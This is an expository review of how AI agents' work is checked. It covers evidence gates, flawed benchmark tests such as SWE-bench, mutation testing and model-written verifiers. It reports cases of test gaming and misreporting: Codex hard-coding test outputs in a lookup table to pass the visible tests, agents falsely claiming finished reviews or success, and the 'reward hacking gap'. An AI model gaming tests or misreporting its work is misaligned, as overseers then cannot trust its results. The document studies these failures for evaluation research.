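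**Responsibility is divided.** People in a group sometimes fail to act because each expects someone else to. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested for a similar effect among agents in a simulated six-step supply chain run by one, three or six companies. Instructions made some agents individually responsible for flagging anomalies and others collectively responsible. Arslan predicted that collective responsibility would do more damage as the number of companies grew, but found no such effect with either of two models, despite making 345,600 requests to each.

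The agents did defer to one another's conclusions. Arslan had another model read their reports and name the step where a fault began. When GPT-4.1 mini ran the chain and no agent had suggested the right step, this auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% from the original documents. Deleting only the line that gave each agent's suspected step raised the 4.1% to 45.2%. When the agents had suggested the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. The auditor mostly repeated the agents' conclusions, which helped only when they were right.

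Splitting up the work can also lead to more checking. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, every file was opened in more of the runs. But when a review was still incomplete, the Claude models gave misleading reports more often than when they worked alone, and the GPT models did so nearly every time, with or without subagents.

### Demanding evidence before accepting the work

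A gate outside the agent can refuse the work until it receives evidence of a check, such as a test log or an exit code (the number a program returns when it finishes, normally zero for success). The agent's statement that the tests passed then no longer matters. *Loop Engineering* (2026) gives a precise rule for when a task *G* may close:

$$\text{close}(G) \Rightarrow \forall q \in \mathcal{E}_{req},\ \exists e \in E(G): e.\text{claim} = q \land e.\text{version} = H(G) \land e.\text{result} = \text{pass}$$

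For every required claim *q*, the evidence *E*(*G*) must include a passing result obtained on the current version of the work, *H*(*G*). Checking that the versions match would have caught GPT-5.6 Sol's report about a file whose final version it had never run.

The gate also has to check that the evidence is genuine. In the design from *Agentic process evidence* (2026), it verifies a digital signature and confirms that nobody has altered the logs, without rerunning the agent's session. Such a gate can fail on GitHub if it skips itself when evidence is missing, because GitHub treats a required check with the status "skipped" as satisfied. If a crash occurs before the test starts, *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) records it as "unknown" and does not accept it as a pass.

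Gates take time, and they can block good work when they fail to record results. In an experiment described in *IACDM* (2026), a gate failed to register test results in several projects. The agents got past it by giving it output from real test runs, and they disclosed this. The gate would also have accepted invented output, because it did not check where the output came from. Corrections can also make the work worse. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, reports had an average quality rating of 4.44 out of 5 with a check at the end and 3.93 with gates at every handoff. In about a third of the cases where a gate caught a wrong figure, the next agent left a gap instead of inserting the right one.

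A more flexible option is to have a model compare the agent's report with its trajectory. Yang and colleagues built such a detector with GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the claims they had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector was sometimes too strict, and once flagged an agent for not confirming that a file existed, though a successful installation normally creates that file. Yang and colleagues wrote both the detector's guidance and the labels used to score it, so it may do worse against other people's judgments.

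A gate proves that a check ran, but not that the check was adequate. *Assay* (2026) describes a gate that demands fresh, signed and independently reviewed evidence, but states that it "does not guarantee the evidence is sufficient". The gate does block one easy trick by refusing work if the number of tests has dropped, without a person's approval, since the last accepted run. *Bounded Loops* (2026) records gates that checked a document's structure and passed it after its content had disappeared. It advises putting every requirement into the gate, because the agent may not follow a requirement that appears only in its instructions.

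One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection tested a plugin against a simulated client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start without hanging. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The agent had run the test and the plugin had passed, so a gate that required the test log would have accepted it.

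## How can wrong work pass the tests, and correct work fail them?

A perfect test would accept every output that meets the task and reject all others. An imperfect test can pass work that doesn't meet the task, which is a false acceptance, or fail work that does, which is a false rejection. Even experienced people can write tests that produce many errors of both kinds.

Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* gives the example of a rule that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. Suppose an agent writes the refund function, and the tests request refunds of $80 and $300 without approval and check that the money is paid. These tests would falsely accept a function that pays every request, as well as one that refuses every refund above $500, even with approval.

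Suppose someone adds a test that requests $800 without approval and checks for an error called "ApprovalRequired". The test catches the function that pays everything. But it also fails a function that blocks the payment with a different error name, even though that function is correct, because the task never specified a name.

### Programs that fit only the visible tests

An agent that can run the tests without limit can keep changing its work until it passes, whether or not the work is right. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests, 59 per task on average, each exercise one feature. The held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine those features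 as real use would. For a database, the visible tests join tables, group rows and filter groups separately, while a held-out test may do all three in one query.

The specification already calls for such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets, so a correct solution should pass both too. The researchers measure the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

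Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their held-out scores varied widely. In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler looked up each input program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

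Codex had written a genuine compiler earlier in the same run. It had 7,900 lines and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But Codex was working inside AIDE, a search program that favours the version with the highest visible score, so AIDE selected the table, as a person choosing by that score alone would have.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked alone but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", although they say this agent was not deliberately cheating. The held-out score is a better guide to quality than the gap, since compilers that didn't work at all had a gap of zero.

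Showing the agent better tests helped only sometimes. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. The researchers suggest that richer tests help an agent that could build the program but had no reason to, and can backfire when the agent isn't able to build it. Larger programs also tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

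### Flawed tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark made from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source software. The agent receives a report or request and the code as it was before the developers' fix. Its patch must then pass hidden tests taken from that fix. The developers wrote these tests to confirm their own patch, so the tests may check for details that only the patch's author could know, and may miss mistakes that the author didn't make.

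In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which was supposed to be free of such problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138:

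- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5% of the 138)** required a particular implementation. One task asked a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A correct fix without a function of that name failed immediately.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** required behavior that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the developers' patch had fixed three, and the tests checked all three.
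- **Other flaws** affected the remaining 5.1%.

OpenAI then recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 tasks in its public part. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The percentages in the two audits have different denominators:

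| Audit | Tasks in the benchmark | Tasks reviewed closely | Tasks found flawed | Share of reviewed tasks | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 731 | 286 | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

The shares of the whole benchmark are minimums because they count every task outside the close review as sound. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. All these percentages measure how many tasks are flawed, not how many correct solutions are rejected, so none of them is a false rejection rate.

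Models sometimes pass tests that should be impossible to pass. By the time of the second audit, the best pass rate on the 731 tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were flawed, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 flawed ones. Tests that check too little could explain some of these passes, but the engineers named this as the main flaw in only about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). The model therefore passed at least 36 tasks with a different main flaw, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description.

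Some of these flaws may have been surmountable, and the model may have guessed or remembered some of the missing details. In the first audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes.

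The first audit could reveal little about false acceptances because it examined only tasks that o3 often failed. If a test accepts almost anything, models usually pass it, so the audit was unlikely to include that task. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests and came from 30 leading agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

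In one of their examples, which resembles the refund rule, the task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The password must be converted to text first, but the original test used only a password that was already text, so twenty-five patches that left out the conversion passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task whose tests check the output of one function but never run a second function that depends on it, so a patch that fixes only the first function passes.

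Estimates of how often tests accept wrong patches vary with the agents studied and the stronger tests used to recheck their work. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three earlier systems on the same benchmark in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. But both mismatches clearly occur in SWE-bench Verified, so its scores may be too low for some tasks and too high for others. Even if these errors cancelled out in the total, a user with one accepted patch would not know whether it was correct.

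### Correct results that break a rule

A test may also check the result thoroughly but ignore how the agent got there or what else it did. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) graded the result and the agent's conduct separately. It gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or arranging an appointment, with a median of 188 files to work from. On 90 of the tasks, an LLM judge applied a list of criteria, some for correctness and others for safety, such as not revealing a private calendar entry in a reply to a clinic.

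Across 12 models and five kinds of agent software, 26,151 of 53,100 runs met every correctness criterion. Of these, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion, and a test of correctness alone would have accepted those failures. Among all 53,100 runs, 15.7% failed a safety criterion.

Some of these failures could do real damage. On a task about freight bills, 214 of 531 runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Others are closer to incomplete answers. In the 20 tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required a plan that kept a child's school pickup covered. Of 531 answers, 422 failed it, and an answer could fail just by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues count six such criteria among the ten that agents failed most in those 20 tasks.

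The judge also made mistakes. When people checked a sample of its safety verdicts, they agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. The overall failure rate may still be about right, even though many individual verdicts are wrong, because the two kinds of error roughly cancel out. The judge passed 94% of individual safety criteria, or 940 of every 1,000. At the sampled error rates, about 34 of those 940 passes should have been failures, and about 25 of the 60 failures should have been passes. This estimate is rough because the sample included only 17 failures.

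One task asked the agent to choose a restaurant for a dinner party and name the files that settled the budget and timing. Of 531 runs, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the right files. These rejections were correct for the task as written, but a user who only wanted somewhere to eat would call them false. The set *C* depends on what the user wants, and a list of criteria is someone's best guess at it.

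The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) also graded correctness and safety together in 12 realistic tasks where an agent might leak data. None of the three agents they tested was fully correct and fully safe on every task.

### Retrying until a test passes

Suppose each attempt at a task has probability *c* of being correct and *w* of being wrong but passing the tests, and that the tests reject no correct work. If an agent makes independent attempts until one passes, the base-rate formula simplifies to

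$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{c}{c+w}$$

With *c* = 0.10 and *w* = 0.05, two thirds of passing attempts are correct. On a harder task, with *c* = 0.01 and the same *w*, one sixth are correct.

Retrying changes the mix of tasks that haven't yet passed, although the share of passing results that are correct stays the same for each kind of task. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks of the easier kind and 100 of the harder kind. On the first attempt, 21 tasks pass on average, and 11 of those results (52%) are correct. The easier tasks tend to pass sooner, so later passes come increasingly from the harder ones. Among tasks that first pass on the twenty-first attempt, 29% of the results are correct. If the agent continues until all 200 tasks have passed, 42% of the results are correct.

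A long series of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the eventual pass, and it can also be a reason to stop. Suppose a correct result that passes is worth 1 and a wrong one that passes is worth −1. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if more than half of the passes on that attempt are correct. In this example, that share is just over 50% on the third attempt and 49% on the fourth, so the agent should stop after three, even if further attempts take no time or compute.

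Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. They let models retry short programming problems until a program passed the ordinary tests, then rechecked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts, because the problems that remained were harder. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. For some weaker models, even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

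These models are old, and their attempts were independent of one another. An agent that sees which tests failed can use that information to fix its program, which raises *c*, or to find a way around the tests, which raises *w*. *SpecBench* (Zhao and colleagues) includes an earlier study in which agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the program on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of a whole training job that used it. The success rate on the visible measure was 26.4 points higher than on the hidden one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps.

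### What held-out tests catch

Held-out tests are good at exposing code that fits the visible tests too closely. A refund function that memorized the answers for $80 and $300 would fail a held-out test for $120. But a function that ignores the approval rule would still pass held-out tests for $120 and $450, because those tests leave out the same cases as the visible ones.

A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed all of the more than 900 programs in the well-known test collection its developers worked against. On *SpecBench*'s tests, which were not used in development, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should refuse, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The original collection checked only that valid programs ran correctly, so more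 hidden tests from it would not have revealed the problem. *SpecBench*'s held-out tests did because they include 61 invalid programs.

Held-out tests also have to stay hidden. If an agent learns which ones it failed and tries again, or if someone uses the held-out scores to pick the best of many versions, the work is being optimized for those tests too, and a final evaluation needs new ones.

### Planting faults to test the tests

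Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small deliberate changes to a working program, each of which should break it, and runs the tests on every altered version, called a mutant. If the tests still pass, they have missed a fault. The mutation score is the share of faults that they catch:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that fail at least one test}}{\text{mutants that behave differently from the original}}$$

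Suppose a correct refund function decides whether to pay with a single line, "approved or amount ≤ 500", and the tests again request $80 and $300 without approval. The tool plants three faults:

- Paying every request passes both tests, so the tests miss this fault.
- Lowering the limit from 500 to 50 fails both tests.
- Changing "≤ 500" to "< 500" passes both tests, because neither requests exactly $500.

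The score is one in three. Two more tests, one for $800 without approval and one for exactly $500, would raise it to three in three.

Code coverage, a more common measure, would not have revealed the problem, because it records only which lines the tests run, and both original tests already run the line that makes the decision. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research showing that coverage does not correlate strongly with a test suite's ability to find faults after controlling for the suite's size, whereas catching planted faults does correlate with catching real ones.

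*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) evaluates Google's mutation testing system on almost 17 million mutants across 760,000 code changes. Most mutants are not worth a developer's time, so the system mutates only changed lines, and it showed reviewers only about 2 million mutants. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) looks back at bugs at Google. Mutation testing of the changes that introduced them would have produced mutants that the existing tests missed but the tests written for the later fix caught. If developers had seen those mutants at the time, they might have written the tests before the bug got through.

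Mutation testing misses faults that nobody thinks to plant. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, cites earlier findings that the standard small changes do not reproduce some types of real fault. Language models can plant more realistic ones. Meta's ACH system generates faults of a chosen kind and then writes tests that catch them. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), the model is given the existing tests before it plants a fault. Any altered program that passes those tests is then run against a larger set to confirm that it is faulty.

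Some changes have no effect. If refunds are in whole cents, "less than $500.01" means the same as "at most $500", so no test can tell the two apart. As *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) points out, no general procedure can identify all such changes, although they are usually a small share of the total.

A bigger problem for checking an agent's work is that mutation testing needs a correct program to start from. Suppose the agent's refund function pays every request. The obvious fault to plant is refusing every request, and the two original tests catch this. The mutation score is 100% even though the approval rule is still missing. Someone has to notice the rule in the task and write a test for it.

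Yu and colleagues could avoid this problem because every SWE-bench task comes with the developers' own patch. They first had a model write tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. They then had a model alter the developers' patch to produce plausible but wrong versions that passed the original tests, and added further tests to target the versions that still passed. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500 tasks.

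Stronger tests can also reject correct work more often. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the *SWE-ABS* team inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that required behavior specific to the developers' patch. The team revised or removed these tests. If any such tests remained, some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct.

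New tests therefore need to be tried on correct work as well as wrong work. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for such trials, covering 619 tasks. But it counts a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, and 342 of its tasks come from SWE-bench Pro. If those tests accept a wrong patch, a better test loses points for rejecting it.

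## Can a model write the checks that its work must pass?

Most tasks outside benchmarks come without tests, so agents often write their own. Suppose the agent repairing the duplicate remover assumes that the customer list runs from newest to oldest. It writes code that keeps the first record for each customer, then tests the code on a sample list it has arranged in the same order. The test passes, but the real list runs from oldest to newest, so the code still keeps outdated addresses. The code and the test share the same mistaken assumption, so more tests of this kind would only make the agent more confident in it.

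### How little an agent's own test reveals

In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents add features to programs in stages, and hidden tests grade each stage. The benchmark compares attempts at the same stage of the same task, some ending with the agent's own tests passing and others with them failing. On average, 52.9% of the work passed the hidden tests when the agent's own tests had passed, and 47.9% when they had failed, so the agent's test results barely predicted the hidden test results.

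Some of these errors could never show up in the agent's own tests. Of 1,304 failed stages, 228 failed because the agent's code prevented the hidden tests from compiling, most often because a function was missing or took the wrong type of input. An agent's own tests call its functions by the names it gave them, so they always match its code.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs for finite element analysis, which simulates physical structures by dividing them into small pieces. The agents had often tested only a few cases, or had checked general properties that an incorrect program can also have. One program passed the tests its agent wrote but failed all six of the benchmark's tests.

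Tests written by other people can miss errors too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed attempts at coding tasks. In 184 of them, the last test run passed and the agent claimed success. That run used the project's existing test suite in 93 cases, and the agent's own script or a selection of tests in the other 91.

*Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) is the study that deals most directly with misreading. It comes from Turing, a company that builds training and evaluation data for AI developers and so has an interest in showing that agents need more such data. The study reports 3,600 attempts at Turing's 45 hardest command-line tasks. Agents ran a check in 76.4% of successful attempts and 76.8% of failed ones. By the odds rule, learning that an agent ran a check would barely change the odds of success. These figures combine all tasks and agents, but *FeatureArc*'s comparison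 within each stage suggests the same conclusion.

In 65.4% of the 2,980 failures that Turing classified, the agent ran checks, read them as passing and declared success. One agent ran its program 100 times to confirm that the output never varied. The output depended on the order in which the program assigned chunks of data to tasks, but the agent had kept that order fixed in every run.

Park attributes 38.4% of the failures to misreading the problem. That share depends heavily on Turing's choice of tasks, because each failure is labeled by the trap that reviewers had identified in the task, and in 18 of the 45 tasks that trap was misreading the problem.

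### VerifierBench: writing a verifier for other people's solutions

In *VerifierBench*, an agent receives a task's instructions and environment, but instead of solving the task it writes a program that must accept or reject any proposed solution. The benchmark then runs this program on hidden solutions, of which 1,566 are valid and 3,427 invalid. The valid ones include reworded or reformatted versions of a reference solution and 504 that take a different approach. The invalid ones include 798 attempts to trick the verifier, for example by faking a sign of success.

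The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks. All 19 models used the same agent software, and their average results varied greatly by type of task:

| What the verifier judges | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to tools, such as a booking request | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| The resulting state, such as a changed order | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
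| Changes to code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

Across all tasks, individual models accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score, accepting 67.4% and rejecting 94.6%. If 30% of the solutions submitted to a verifier with these rates were correct, about 84% of those it accepted would be correct.

But the average of 67.4% hides an all-or-nothing pattern. In a separate set of runs, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted every valid solution on 123 tasks, none on 76 and some on 23. On those 76 tasks, an agent could keep submitting correct work and never have it accepted. Among nine models with results examined task by task, verifiers that rejected everything produced 88% to 96% of all false rejections.

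A high rejection rate is weak evidence that a verifier is careful. On tasks about the resulting state, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attempted tricks, but only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

### Requirements that the task never stated

In one task, a customer had ordered a mechanical keyboard, headphones, an office chair, a cycling helmet and hiking boots. The customer wanted the three office items removed or, if that was impossible, the order sent to a different address. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that recognized office items from a list of words. The list included "keyboard", "chair" and "headset" but not "headphones", so the verifier counted two office items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions without checking what had happened to the order. Three of the model's verifiers, across two related tasks, had the same gap.

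The word list required every office item to be described in one of the listed words, a requirement that the task never stated. *VerifierBench* traces 119 false rejections to 16 verifiers with such unjustified requirements. One verifier for a banking task rejected any solution that looked up a customer's past disputes, although the bank's rules allowed this. Another, for a bug in Django, rejected changes to any file named "\_\_init\_\_.py", including the one that the valid solutions changed.

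The agents had tested these verifiers, but in eight of the 16 cases they had tried only solutions that happened to meet the unjustified requirement. The agent that wrote the Django verifier never tried a fix in the forbidden place. It tested the verifier with a fix in a different file and repaired several technical problems until the verifier accepted that fix. In the other eight cases, including the headphones, the agent never saw its verifier accept a complete solution, and said so in its final message. The researchers chose these 16 verifiers to explain failures, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

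Model-written verifiers can also leave requirements out. When a task was to change only the location in a user's profile, Claude Opus 4.8's verifier accepted all six valid solutions, but it also accepted 12 of the 18 invalid ones because it didn't properly check that the name and e-mail address had stayed the same.

Ordinary tests written by models have similar problems. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) found that between 60% and 73% of model-written test cases were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. The rest specified a wrong result. If 70% of test cases are correct and their errors are independent, a correct program has only about a 17% chance of passing five out of five.

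That paper's method compares several candidate programs and ranks them by how many tests they pass, which should favour correct programs as long as most tests are correct. The method can fail when the programs and tests share a misreading. Suppose six of ten tests are correct, but only one of those six covers the point that the model misread, and the other four tests repeat the misreading. A correct program passes six tests, while a program with the same misreading passes nine, because it fails only the test that exposes it.

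### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Formal verification proves that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input, instead of testing a few. The proof is only as useful as the specification's preconditions, which describe what the program may assume about its inputs, and its postconditions, which describe what must be true when the program finishes.

Suppose the postcondition of a sorting program says only that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The proof would be valid and the program useless. A complete postcondition also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times:

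$$\big(\forall i<j:\ \text{out}[i]\le \text{out}[j]\big)\ \land\ \text{multiset}(\text{out})=\text{multiset}(\text{in})$$

A multiset records how often each element occurs. If the postcondition compared ordinary sets instead, a program that turned [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] could still pass.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, tested whether models can write such statements for 110 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The models received each program's code, a plain-English description and some tests, and had to add the specification and whatever else the proof needed. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel and receiving the proof checker's error messages, succeeded on 108 programs within eight attempts.

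The researchers then compared the preconditions and postconditions with an expert's. For 106 of the 110 programs, the two versions were logically equivalent.

The tests contributed to this result because Dafny checks them using only the specification, not the code. If a test asserts that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3], Dafny cannot prove it from a postcondition that only requires the output to be in order, and the model has to try again. In 7 of 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the code matched its specification and only the tests exposed a weak or missing postcondition.

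Ordinary tests can't catch a specification that demands too much. One program searched a list for a value and was allowed to return any position where it occurred. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition requiring the first position. The code happened to return the first position, so the proof succeeded and every test passed. Faria and colleagues exposed the mistake by adding a statement that a search for 3 in the list [3, 2, 1, 3] must return the first position. This should be impossible to prove, because 3 also occurs at the end of the list. After they added such statements for the four programs whose specifications differed from the expert's, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four specifications.

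These are good results, but the models had help that an agent with a new task lacks. The researchers had selected and refined the programs and supplied the tests, so a misunderstanding of the description would soon have come to light. In all four mismatches, the faulty specification agreed with the code, which suggests that the models had partly described what the code did instead of what it was supposed to do. If the code had been wrong, it could still have passed verification against such a specification.

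### A sound checker with the wrong question

A reliable checker is not enough if the model gives it the wrong thing to check. The preprint *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a system in which a model split mathematics problems into subproblems and solved them, a symbolic algebra program checked the solutions, and the system combined the results. The algebra program was correct in all 42 of its own test cases, but the model chose what the program checked and sometimes gave it the wrong subproblems.

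On 20 problems, the whole system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the same kind of model working alone solved all 20 every time. The system couldn't have improved on that perfect score, so the comparison doesn't show whether checking would help with harder problems. It does show that splitting up the work can introduce errors that correct checks of the parts won't catch.

Yin also gives an example of an incomplete answer. A problem asked for every value of *a* that gives a function a maximum of 3. The correct values were 0 and 2, but the model proposed only 2. The checker substituted 2 into the problem, confirmed that it worked, and accepted the answer. Substitution tests only the proposed values, so it can't reveal a missing one. Solving for all the values and comparing them with the model's answer would have exposed the error.

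### Writing the checks before the work

A model that writes tests after its code may copy the code's mistakes into them. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) had models write tests after seeing faulty code. Those tests caught 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently of the code.

Writing the tests first removes that source of error, but the model can still misread the task. The agent in the opening example could have written its newest-to-oldest sample list before working on the code, and its test would have been just as misleading. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models a description of the intended behavior and inputs already known to trigger faults, so the models only had to state the correct result. Their tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults. *Specification Grounding Drives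 Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that a person still has to write a correct specification.

### Having a planner write the checks

In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write the checks and a different model do the work. In their system, VeriMAP, a planner divides a task into steps and writes checks for each one, either as short programs or as instructions for an LLM judge. A weaker model carries out the steps without seeing the overall task. If a step fails its checks, the weaker model tries again, and after three failures the planner makes a new plan.

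The checks caught a subtle error in an Olympiad problem, which asked for a number *x* that can never solve the following equation, whatever the value of *a*:

$$(1+a)x^4+x^3-(3a+2)x^2-4a=0$$

The weaker model rearranged the equation to isolate *a*, found that the denominator was zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, and gave both as answers. A verifier with no specific checks accepted both. VeriMAP's planner had written a check that substituted each answer into the original equation. At 2 the left side is 16 whatever the value of *a*, so 2 never solves the equation and is a correct answer. At −2 the left side is 0, so −2 solves the equation for every *a*. The check rejected −2, and the model corrected its answer.

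Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a similar system whose verifier received only the step's instructions and had to decide for itself what to check. Both used GPT-4.1 as planner and GPT-4o-mini for the steps. The last column below follows from the published percentages, which appear to be shares of all tasks:

| Benchmark | Checks | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Share of accepted work that is correct |
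|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | Generic | 28.4% | 71.6% | 0% | 28% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | Planner's | 40.5% | 23.0% | 21.6% | 45% |
| Olympiads (mathematics) | Generic | 29.0% | 65.4% | 1.4% | 30% |
| Olympiads (mathematics) | Planner's | 41.2% | 55.4% | 1.0% | 42% |

On the programming tasks, the generic verifier accepted everything, which is no better than omitting the check. The planner's checks rejected much of the wrong work, but also about half of the correct work. On the Olympiad problems, the planner's checks accepted about 94% of the final wrong answers, slightly more than the generic verifier's 92%. The checks may still have helped, because VeriMAP retries rejected work and the wrong answers left at the end are mostly those that had passed. But the answers they accepted were still wrong more often than right.

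GPT-4.1, the stronger model, solved 36.5% of the programming tasks and 40.8% of the Olympiad problems on its own. VeriMAP scored 4 points higher on the programming tasks and 0.4 points higher on the Olympiad problems. With o3 as planner, VeriMAP scored 9.8 points higher than o3 alone on the Olympiad problems. The result depends on the planner and the task. On questions that required searching through news articles, the generic verifier did better than the planner's checks when either o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 was the planner.

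In VeriMAP, the worker doesn't write its own checks, but the planner writes both the checks and the worker's instructions. If the planner misreads the task, the worker will follow the wrong instructions and pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies heavily on the planner's ability.

### Using criteria set by people

People can supply an understanding of the task that doesn't come from the model. In Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025), *VeriLA*, practitioners define what each agent should do and what counts as success. A subtraction agent's result, for example, must be correct, have the right format and be based on enough information. An LLM judge scores the work against these criteria. A small statistical model combines those scores with other signals, such as the agent's uncertainty, to predict whether a person would call the step a failure. Its predictions were correct about 88%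 of the time on average across four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems.

Three people labelled each of 1,975 steps from grade-school mathematics problems, and they often disagreed (kappa = 0.41). Sung and colleagues kept only the 973 steps on which all three agreed, so the model learned from the clearer half of the cases and may do worse on the rest. They also removed plans with faulty instructions or badly assigned steps before the agents started work. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of whether human criteria catch a misreading of the whole task.

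### Trying each check on known cases

Running a verifier on a known correct solution is a simple way to check whether it rejects everything. In one set of *VerifierBench* runs, 75 of GPT-6 Astra's 222 verifiers rejected everything, and these accounted for 551 of its 587 false rejections. One correct solution per task would have exposed all 75. The agent would still have had to repair them, and *VerifierBench* did not test how often it could.

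More thinking time did not solve the problem. With the same agent software, GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same at high effort as at low effort. At high effort, it often used up its 20 allowed test runs exploring the task. On 30 of 32 banking and retail tasks, it reached that limit before writing any verifier.

Doing the task can help an agent find a correct result to check against. Claude Opus 4.8 twice wrote a verifier for a request to exchange a pair of earbuds, using different agent software each time. In one run it made the exchange, recorded the resulting order and used that as a reference, and the verifier accepted all nine valid solutions. In the other run it only worked out what the exchange should look like, and the verifier rejected all nine. Both verifiers rejected all eight invalid solutions.

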